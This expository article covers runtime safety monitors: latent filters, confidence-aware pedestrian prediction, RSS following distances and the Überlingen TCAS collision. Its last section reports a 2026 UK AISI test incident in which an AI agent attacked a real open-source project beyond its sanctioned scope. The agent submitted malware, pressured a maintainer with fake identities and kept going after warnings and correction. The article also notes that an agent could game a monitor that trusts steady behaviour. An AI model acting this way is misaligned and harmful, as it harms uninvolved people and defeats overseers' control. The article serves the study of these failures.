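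In one test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while its world model received delayed images. The adaptive filter prevented about twice as many failures as the next-best filter. To avoid excessive caution, Cao and Bansal cap the distance at a value calibrated on earlier runs. They note that filtering can make new runs differ from those earlier ones, because the earlier runs may contain no recovery movements.

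Both methods measure errors in z, so neither can detect a variable that z omits and that does not affect it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂. With simple values for their constants, and with x₁ and the control command at 0, the hidden variable grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the safety margin is

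h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it reaches 1 after 4.6 units of time, and h then becomes negative. In both cases the latent state stays at 0 and the model predicts it perfectly. A monitor that receives only the latent state and the commands therefore cannot distinguish the two runs, however it is calibrated.

The result is less severe if the hidden variable stays within limits. Suppose pans with the same latent state can differ in temperature, but none is more than 4°C hotter than a reference pan. A filter that keeps the reference pan below 68°C then keeps them all below 72°C. Mootz and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, with a second margin for errors in the model's predictions. The 4°C limit is also a premise about temperature, and the engineers have to establish it with a sensor that the robot might not have.

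## Predicting where a pedestrian means to go

No instrument can measure where a walking person means to go. A nearby robot has to infer this from the person's movements, and the person may change course at any moment. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a monitor for a small quadcopter that flies through a room where someone is walking. The monitor estimates how well the robot's model currently predicts the person's steps, which is easier than estimating where the person is going.

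### A walker who usually takes the best step

The model assumes that the person is heading for a known point g. It scores each possible step u from the current position x:

Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|

This is the length of the step plus the distance that would remain to the goal, with a minus sign so that shorter routes score higher. The person takes step u with probability

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

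where the sum covers every step the person could take. Researchers call this the noisy-rationality model, because the person usually takes a good step but sometimes a worse one. The number β, which is never negative, sets how much the score matters.

Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and each step covers 1 metre. A step straight towards the goal leaves 4 metres and scores −5, while a step to the side leaves 5.1 metres and scores −6.1. The direct step is about 59,000 times as likely as the sideways one if β is 10, but only 6% more likely if β is 0.05.

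### Trust in the model as a hidden state

Fisac and colleagues interpret β, traditionally called the rationality coefficient, as confidence in the model. Someone who walks around spilled coffee looks irrational to a robot that has not detected the spill, although the detour is sensible. A low β means only that the robot's score Q does not explain the person's steps. The cause may be a spill, a destination missing from the robot's list or a phone call, and the monitor does not have to identify it.

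The monitor treats β as a hidden state and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every step. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten possible values of β were enough. The principle is easier to follow with two values and eight possible headings. If the model is trustworthy, the person takes the expected heading with probability 90%, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other seven. If the model is useless, each heading has a probability of 12.5%. The robot starts with a trust of 0.9, meaning a 90% probability that the model is trustworthy. After one step in an unexpected direction, its trust is

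(0.9 × 0.1/7) / (0.9 × 0.1/7 + 0.1 × 0.125) ≈ 0.51

| | Trust in the model | Chance that the next step takes the expected heading | Chance of each other heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 82% | 2.5% |
| After one unexpected step | 0.51 | 52% | 6.9% |
| After two unexpected steps | 0.11 | 21% | 11% |

The smallest set of headings with at least an 80% chance of containing the next step grows from one to six, then seven. The robot still does not know where the person is going, but after two steps it no longer relies on its guess. The full model would assign most of the remaining 10% to the two headings beside the expected one, so a slight swerve would lower trust less than in this example and a sharp turn would lower it more.

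A long record of expected steps would make the monitor slow to react to unexpected ones. After ten expected steps, the odds in favour of the model would be over three billion to one, and trust would return to near one half only after ten unexpected steps. Fisac and colleagues therefore shift the belief slightly towards equal probabilities between updates, which gives older steps less weight. If each shift splits 10% of the belief equally between the two possibilities, trust never exceeds 0.95, and two unexpected steps reduce it to about 0.2.

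The robot can also keep a joint belief over several possible goals and β. Low trust then means that none of those goals explains the person's steps.

### A certificate for two moving bodies

The robot applies the model repeatedly to compute the probability of each position the person might occupy at each future moment. When trust is high, the likely positions form a narrow band towards the goal, but when it is low, they spread in all directions, as far as the person could walk in that time.

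The quadcopter will not follow its own plan perfectly either, because the planner ignores inertia and wind. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, which calculates in advance how far the robot can stray from a planned path if outside disturbances stay within a stated limit. Under that condition, the quadcopter stays inside a box around each planned position. They count a collision whenever the quadcopter enters a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person. If the box is 0.2 metres wide, a person anywhere within a 0.5-metre-wide square centred on the planned position could be in a collision.

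The probability of a collision at that moment is therefore at most the predicted probability that the person will be in the larger square. The planner rejects a position if this probability exceeds 1%. The certificate combines a worst-case bound for the robot with a probabilistic prediction for the person. It depends on the premises that the disturbances stay within their limit and that the predicted probabilities are right.

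This bound covers one moment at a time. Fisac and colleagues estimate the collision probability of a whole flight as the highest probability at any single moment, and they acknowledge that this errs "on the side of optimism". If each of ten moments has a collision probability of 0.9%, the planner accepts the flight, but the probability of a collision somewhere along it could be as high as 9%. They answer that the robot replans continually and can react as the estimated risk rises, but this helps only while the robot has time and space to move away.

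The 1% threshold is also weak when predictions are vague. Suppose the person is equally likely to be anywhere within 3 metres of a point. The chance that they are in any given half-metre square is then 0.9%, so the planner would accept every position in that circle. Widening the prediction therefore makes the robot avoid a larger area only until the chance in each square falls below 1%.

### Forty-eight recorded walks

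Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system and simulated a quadcopter flying past the recorded walkers. They compared the adaptive monitor with two robots with fixed β, one at 10 (always confident) and one at 0.05 (never confident).

When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three robots kept similar distances, and having to learn that its model was good did not slow the adaptive robot. In another set-up, people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to people. In the last set-up, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

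The safety benefit therefore appeared in only one of the three set-ups. Each set-up had 16 walks, too few to test the 1% threshold, because even 16 walks without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 17% at the 95% confidence level. The recorded people also could not react to the simulated robot, though Fisac and colleagues did fly a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

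### A turn in the last second

The monitor's trust depends on steps the person has already taken. Two people may walk identically towards a door until one turns off to greet a friend. Before the turn, the robot's observations of the two are indistinguishable, so the monitor must give both the same trust. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, a later paper on the same method, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a person can always move in a way that the model assigned too little probability.

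In the experiments, people walked at about 1 metre per second, while the planner limited the quadcopter to 0.25 metres per second. If a person a metre away turns and walks towards the quadcopter, they reach it in a second, during which it can move only 25 centimetres. The certificate accounts for such a turn only through the probability assigned to it beforehand, which is small after a long, steady approach. Trust in the model can also be high when the person's destination is not on its list. If that destination lies behind a listed one, every step fits the model until the person walks past the listed one.

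The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues regard this as cautious because someone who steps aside reduces the danger, but it is not cautious when a curious child walks up to the quadcopter. A designer who wants to cover every change of mind can assume only that people move no faster than a fixed speed, though the robot must then keep much further away from them.

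The starting belief matters too, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested this with a self-driving car and pedestrians hidden from its view. When the car's initial probability that a pedestrian was there was 0, it hit 100% of those who appeared suddenly and 95.8% of those who stopped suddenly. For pedestrians who hesitated, raising that probability to 0.2 reduced the collision rate from 39.2% to 3.3%.

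### Updating the guarantee for another driver

Fisac and colleagues' score Q covers only distance, but drivers also respond to lanes, stop signs and other cars. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) therefore apply the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a bell curve for another driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the curve's variance by β, which ranges from 1 (full trust) down to 0.03, where the curve is almost six times as wide.

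From the resulting range of controls, they calculate every position the other car could reach within three seconds. This calculation is normally too slow to repeat while driving, so they train a second neural network in advance to give the reachable positions for any range of controls. Checking for a collision then took an average of 0.0037 seconds.

The method was tested on two recorded traffic scenes in which the self-driving car approached a junction at 21 metres per second. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign while the surrounding cars waited, which had misled the predictor.

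| Scene | Distance to the stop line when the car detected danger, with β updated | Same distance with full trust throughout |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m | 10.49 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.83 m |

The car needed 22 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². It crashed in both scenes with full trust, but with β updated it stopped before the line in both, braking at less than half the maximum.

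Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of β by hand to make the car safe in these same two scenes. They had also picked the scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, so the results do not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

The reachable positions also do not cover everything the other driver might do. At full trust, the calculation uses only the central 7.5% of each bell curve, and at the lowest trust its range covers about 41% of the original curve. The calculation lets the driver hold an extreme control within that range for the full three seconds, which makes the set larger than these percentages suggest. But a driver who steers more sharply than the range allows can leave the set.

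### Goals with several parts

A person may want to visit two places and keep away from a third. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) represents such intentions as formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. For example, ◇A ∧ □¬B means "eventually reach A, and never enter B". If a map has five marked regions and the person either seeks or avoids each one, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible intentions.

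For each intention, the monitor calculates the shortest route that would fulfil it. As the person moves from cell to cell, it updates the 32 probabilities using the noisy-rationality model, which treats a move as more likely the less distance it leaves to travel. To allow for changes of mind, at every step the monitor also takes 30% of each intention's probability and divides the total equally among all 32.

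Yoon and Sankaranarayanan allow only intentions that a finite path can reveal, by reaching the sought regions or entering a forbidden one. This excludes the intention to keep returning to a region forever, because no finite record can show whether someone has it. Henzinger and Saraç's requests and acknowledgements have the same limitation.

The monitor was tested on simulated robots and on 277 recorded stretches of people walking in a room. A prediction counted as correct if it gave the true position a probability of at least 1%. Nearly 70% of predictions made ten steps ahead were correct. On a map of 2,500 cells, that is much better than chance, but a planner that treated every cell below 1% as safe would have treated the true position as safe in the remaining 30% or so.

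Allowing for changes of mind limits long-range predictions. The monitor replaces 30% of the belief at each future step too, so the current belief has a weight of only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% in choosing the intention for the tenth step. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan expect a model in which intentions persist to be more accurate.

A monitor that assumes a pedestrian's goal is fixed can fail badly when the goal changes. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), a simulated target headed for three goals in turn. The methods that treated the goal as fixed missed the first change, and after the second they inferred a goal in the opposite direction from the target's motion. The methods that treated the goal as a changing hidden state recovered quickly.

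### Five people in one room

Early versions of these monitors ran slowly, so the robots had to move slowly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates 8,192 possible futures of a person in parallel on a graphics processor. Each future starts with a goal and a value of β drawn from the current belief. For one person, the program makes about 125 predictions a second.

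The program was tested with a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With five people and 21 possible goals, it still updated its predictions 11 times a second, and the robot moved at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues then ruled out high speeds for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This freed space, but it added the premise that a person standing still will not set off quickly. They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, which the model does not include.

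### What a person wants and how well they pursue it

In the noisy-rationality model, β and Q appear only as a product, so a person with β = 10 and score Q takes each step with the same probability as one with β = −10 and score −Q. The first person wants to reach the door and is good at it, while the second wants to avoid the door and almost always chooses badly. Fisac and colleagues exclude the second person by fixing Q in advance and never letting β be negative, but no observed step could justify that choice.

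Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, the action the person takes in each situation:

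p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, namely the planner p that produces π whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the same construction works for the larger set of actions.

It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

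- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always fails.

A reasonable explanation also has to include which actions were mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the program longer. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the reasonable one, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

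These results depend on a programming language that does not artificially favour one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that reasonable explanations are more complex, and they state this as a conjecture. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that we cannot identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's motives must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions that people did not learn from observation.

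Even if we assume that a person is noisily rational, their behaviour determines the reward only up to an amount that depends on their situation, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Suppose a person gains some satisfaction on arriving at each place and loses the same amount on leaving it. This adds an equal amount to the total reward of every route between two points, so the person's choices stay the same.

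Beliefs add further ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, more than one combination of wants, beliefs and patience can explain the same behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may accept the risk or believe the car will stop. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to observe people in tasks where their wants are known, such as avoiding obstacles while driving, and estimate their skill or beliefs from how they act.

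### When predicting motion is enough

A robot that only has to avoid a collision arguably does not need to know what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the person's policy completely, and they point out that this observer can already predict every action. A person who wants to reach the door takes the same steps as one who wants to avoid it but fails, so the quadcopter can keep clear of either without knowing which one it is facing.

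This reply holds as long as the robot knows how the person acts in the situations that will arise. Real robots observe only part of a person's policy and have to extrapolate the rest, so different explanations of the same behaviour can lead to different predictions. Suppose someone crosses a hall to the east door every morning, perhaps to get outside or only out of habit. Both explanations predict the same path until a caretaker locks the door. Someone who wants to get outside will then turn towards the west door, possibly across the robot's path, while someone following a habit will walk up to the locked one. If the robot has assumed habit and the person turns, the monitor's trust in the robot's prediction will fall only after the turn.

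*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem for AI systems in changed surroundings. It covers the actions possible under each explanation that fits the observed behaviour. A robot that followed this approach in the hall would keep both routes clear from the moment it learned the door was locked.

The robot's own presence also changes the situation, as Lu and colleagues observed, and some people may exploit its predictions. In the example with eight headings, two expected steps raise trust from 0.11 back to 0.86. Someone who wants to block the robot could therefore walk steadily until it is close, then turn. An AI agent that knows how its monitor works could use the same tactic. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies a safety filter that uses the robot's belief about a pedestrian. It warns of such opponents, so it seeks a probabilistic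 guarantee that does not require the robot's inference to be right.

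## Limits on other drivers' and pilots' behaviour in place of guesses about intent

A driver following another car needs to know how suddenly it might stop, not where it is going. A certificate can therefore replace a guess about intent with a limit on behaviour, such as the hardest braking another driver will use. The certificate applies whatever that driver intends, as long as the braking stays within the limit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such limits, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

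### A safe following distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For two cars driving in the same direction, the rule against hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum distance between them:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

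- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_r is the least the rear car brakes afterwards
- b_f is the most the front car brakes

If the result is negative, d is 0. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

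Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to start braking at b_r or harder within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision relies on b_r being smaller than b_f. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both stand still. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it from closing in either case. A car with several others around it can do this calculation for each of them and obey the strictest result.

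When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake. With the same figures for both cars, they need about 131 metres between them. This premise requires more of the other driver, who has to notice the danger and brake, whereas a driver in front only has to avoid braking too hard.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked both cases with KeYmaera X, the prover behind the aircraft monitors. They proved that cars following the rules do not collide, and that the distances are minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted combination of acceleration and braking ends in a collision. A designer who wants a shorter gap therefore has to change one of the limits. The printed formula for cars driving in the same direction has ρ instead of ρ², apparently by mistake, since the distance would then be too short for response times above one second.

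The proofs assume that both cars keep within the limits on acceleration and braking. They use simple equations of motion without tyre friction, so the value of b_r is a further premise about the road. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement to future work because their proofs assume that a car stops before it reverses, and a car can drift left and then right without stopping.

### What the following car can observe

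Now suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 40.4 metres but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², for which the safe distance is 45.4 metres. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). If it only holds its speed during the response time, it stops with less than half a metre to spare. As with Platzer's ball, a broken premise removes the guarantee but does not always lead to harm.

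The monitor that Strauss and Mitsch derived from their proof checks both cars. In one simulation, a faulty controller let the rear car keep accelerating when it should have braked, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash. But the monitor can only check the front car's braking once it has begun. Before that, it can't distinguish a driver who is about to brake at 10 m/s² from one who will never brake harder than 8 m/s².

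An alarm at that point can still help, because the rear car would avoid the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. But the car may not have enough grip to brake that hard, and it is too late to add the missing 5 metres to the gap.

A following car needs an upper bound on how hard the car in front can brake, but earlier stops supply only lower bounds. A stop at 6 m/s² shows that the front car can brake at least that hard, and a thousand gentle stops do not rule out a harder one. For its own braking, though, the following car needs a lower bound on grip, which each firm stop supplies for that stretch of road.

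Large collections of driving data have a similar weakness, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove for accidents. If an event has a small probability p in each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that 1/p hours of driving contain no such event is at least 13%, and about 37% for very small p. If drivers exceed the braking limit once in a million hours, a million hours of recordings may well contain no example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the software would require repeating the test.

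### Who chooses the numbers

The rear car cannot determine the true value of b_f, so someone has to choose a value to assume. A higher value covers more drivers but requires longer gaps. The last column of the table assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the required distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Distance needed | Cars per hour in one lane |
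|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,440 |
| No limit (the car may stop dead) | 65.4 m | 1,030 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so that all drivers and manufacturers can make the same assumptions about one another. The values could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry and icy roads.

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers of safety models for automated driving must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the term with someone who might jump sideways into the road. A designer could allow for such a jump at every moment, or could use experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable. In a white paper on applying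 the standard, IEEE points out that human drivers also rely on such assumptions.

An assumption such as "the car in front brakes no harder than b_f" still needs a value for b_f. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, a companion guide from 2024, describes ways to find values that suit the scenario and the road. It leaves much of the choice to each system's developers and testers, so two manufacturers could follow the standard and still assume different limits for the same car in front.

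The choice of limit also determines how much risk remains. Suppose a car encounters another driver making an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops exceeds the assumed limit. The premise then fails once in a million hours. To keep deaths from this cause below one per billion hours, fewer than one failure in 1,000 could be fatal.

### Blame and feasibility

Critics can object to any choice of limits. Worst-case limits obstruct traffic, while reasonable ones fail in rare emergencies, when a guarantee matters most.

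The table shows that a worst-case limit on braking would cut the capacity of a lane by about a third. A worst-case limit on steering would restrict traffic more, because a driver in the next lane can always swerve, and a car that allowed for this could never drive beside another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car with others on all sides, which no action can make absolutely safe. They write that a self-driving car would have to stay in the parking lot to rule out such situations. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver-assistance systems, likewise warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic.

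To answer the objection about emergencies, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues change the certificate's guarantee. RSS guarantees that a car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. If all road users keep to the limits and respond properly, there are no accidents. An independent paper, *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), likewise describes avoiding every collision others could cause as "neither meaningful nor possible".

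The argument from feasibility is convincing, because no car on a shared road can guard against everything others might do. The argument from blame is weaker as an account of safety, since a collision at 23 km/h injures the passengers whoever is at fault. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child exceeds the assumed limit without doing anything wrong. A stated limit does have a practical advantage over a guess about intent, because engineers can measure how often drivers exceed it.

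### Two instructions over Überlingen

Aviation goes beyond setting limits and gives pilots instructions. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report their height. At cruising height, TCAS warns the pilots when another aircraft is about 48 seconds from its closest approach, and at about 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS then relies on the intruder manoeuvring as instructed, rather than flying straight as Mitsch and Platzer's verified manoeuvre required.

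This premise failed near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two, killing all 71. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the sequence in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. The controller in Zurich responsible for keeping them apart was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, and the controller also had to attend to a delayed flight to another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

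| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
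| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when TCAS instructed them to climb. The co-pilot, who had no official role on this flight, pointed out the contradiction, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. According to a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately.

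The people involved relied on wrong premises about one another. By following TCAS, the Boeing's crew relied on the Tupolev to climb, but the controller was telling the Tupolev to descend, over the radio frequency both crews were using. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's navigator said the Boeing would pass beneath them, although the Tupolev was descending too. BFU suggests that the captain may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction.

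BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. BFU also criticised the staffing in Zurich and the unclear international rules. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but elsewhere described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be dangerous.

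### Checking whether the other aircraft complies

A rule makes pilots more likely to comply, and TCAS can also check whether they do. The Boeing's unit was receiving the Tupolev's height, which indicated that the Tupolev was not climbing. The unit then instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster to resolve the continuing conflict. But the Tupolev was descending too, so the faster descent brought the two aircraft closer in height.

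Both aircraft carried TCAS Version 7, which could reverse an instruction only under these conditions:

- the new direction would give a larger vertical distance at the closest approach, and more than 100 feet
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction
- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first instruction
- at least 4 seconds remained before the calculated collision

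The two time conditions allowed a reversal for about 23 seconds, so the height conditions must have prevented it. The aircraft had started only about 50 feet apart and had descended almost together. The BFU explains that the conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that with the change, TCAS would have reversed its instructions in time for the Boeing to avoid the collision, provided its crew obeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) reports that a revised version followed in 2004, after European observers had found weaknesses in encounters where one aircraft did not follow its instruction. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the fault that Version 7.1 had to correct was a failure to reverse instructions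 when both aircraft climb or descend within 100 feet of each other.

Version 7.1 monitors whether each aircraft responds correctly. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, if one does not, the system reverses the instruction to the aircraft that is complying. If the other aircraft has no TCAS, the system reverses its instruction when both aircraft move in the same vertical direction. The certificate then requires one crew to obey both the first instruction and the reversal, and enough time for the second manoeuvre to work, instead of requiring both crews to obey the first instruction.

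The vertical separation gained from a reversal depends heavily on how early it comes. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, both descending at 1,500 feet per minute. One crew receives a reversal, takes 5 seconds to react and then pulls up at a quarter of g until their aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. If the reversal comes 20 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft pass about 590 feet apart vertically. If it comes 10 seconds before, the separation is about 100 feet, and at 5 seconds it is zero.

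Some of the time after the first instruction passes before the monitor can distinguish a crew that is disobeying from one that is slow. Pilots have 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and an aircraft that was already descending takes longer to start climbing. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column 6 seconds after the instruction to climb, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Three seconds later, the pilot pushed the column forward. An early reversal could have caused a new conflict if the crew had then decided to climb.

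A crew can also change its manoeuvre after the reversal. Five seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew began to pull up, and in the last second they tried to climb sharply. If the Boeing had just begun to climb after a late reversal, the two aircraft could still have collided. TCAS can detect non-compliance only from an aircraft's movement, so it cannot rule out such a change in advance.

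The check also works only if the other aircraft has a working transponder and at least one of the two aircraft has the new software. When Version 7.1 came out, the US Federal Aviation Administration expected older versions to remain in use for the foreseeable future where regulators allowed them, according to a report quoted by Flight Safety Foundation.

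## The aims of an AI agent: the UK test incident of July 2026

Limits on behaviour work for drivers and pilots because a car or an aircraft can move in only a few ways. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools, can do so many things that nobody can list every limit in advance. Its operators therefore rely on the broader premise that the agent is not pursuing an aim they would reject.

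Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a model that doesn't recognise an action as harmful needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. After an incident in July 2026, researchers tried to determine whether the model had recognised the harm.

### A real target in a simulated exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In the test, an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

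XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In some tasks, the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to the part of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the prohibited part in 7 of them.

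In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the exercise downloaded software from a public code-sharing site, and it chose a project there whose developers had no connection with the test. It submitted a code change containing malware and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It continued after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer refused the change, and the run ended when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

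During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If the model really believed the maintainer was simulated, its aims might have been acceptable and only its beliefs about the world wrong.

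### Replaying the run with the mistake corrected

One way to test this explanation is to correct the mistake and see whether the attack stops. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the results of such a test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it direct questions.

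With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 statements included, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 replays, so the true rate is at least 89% at the 95% confidence level. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

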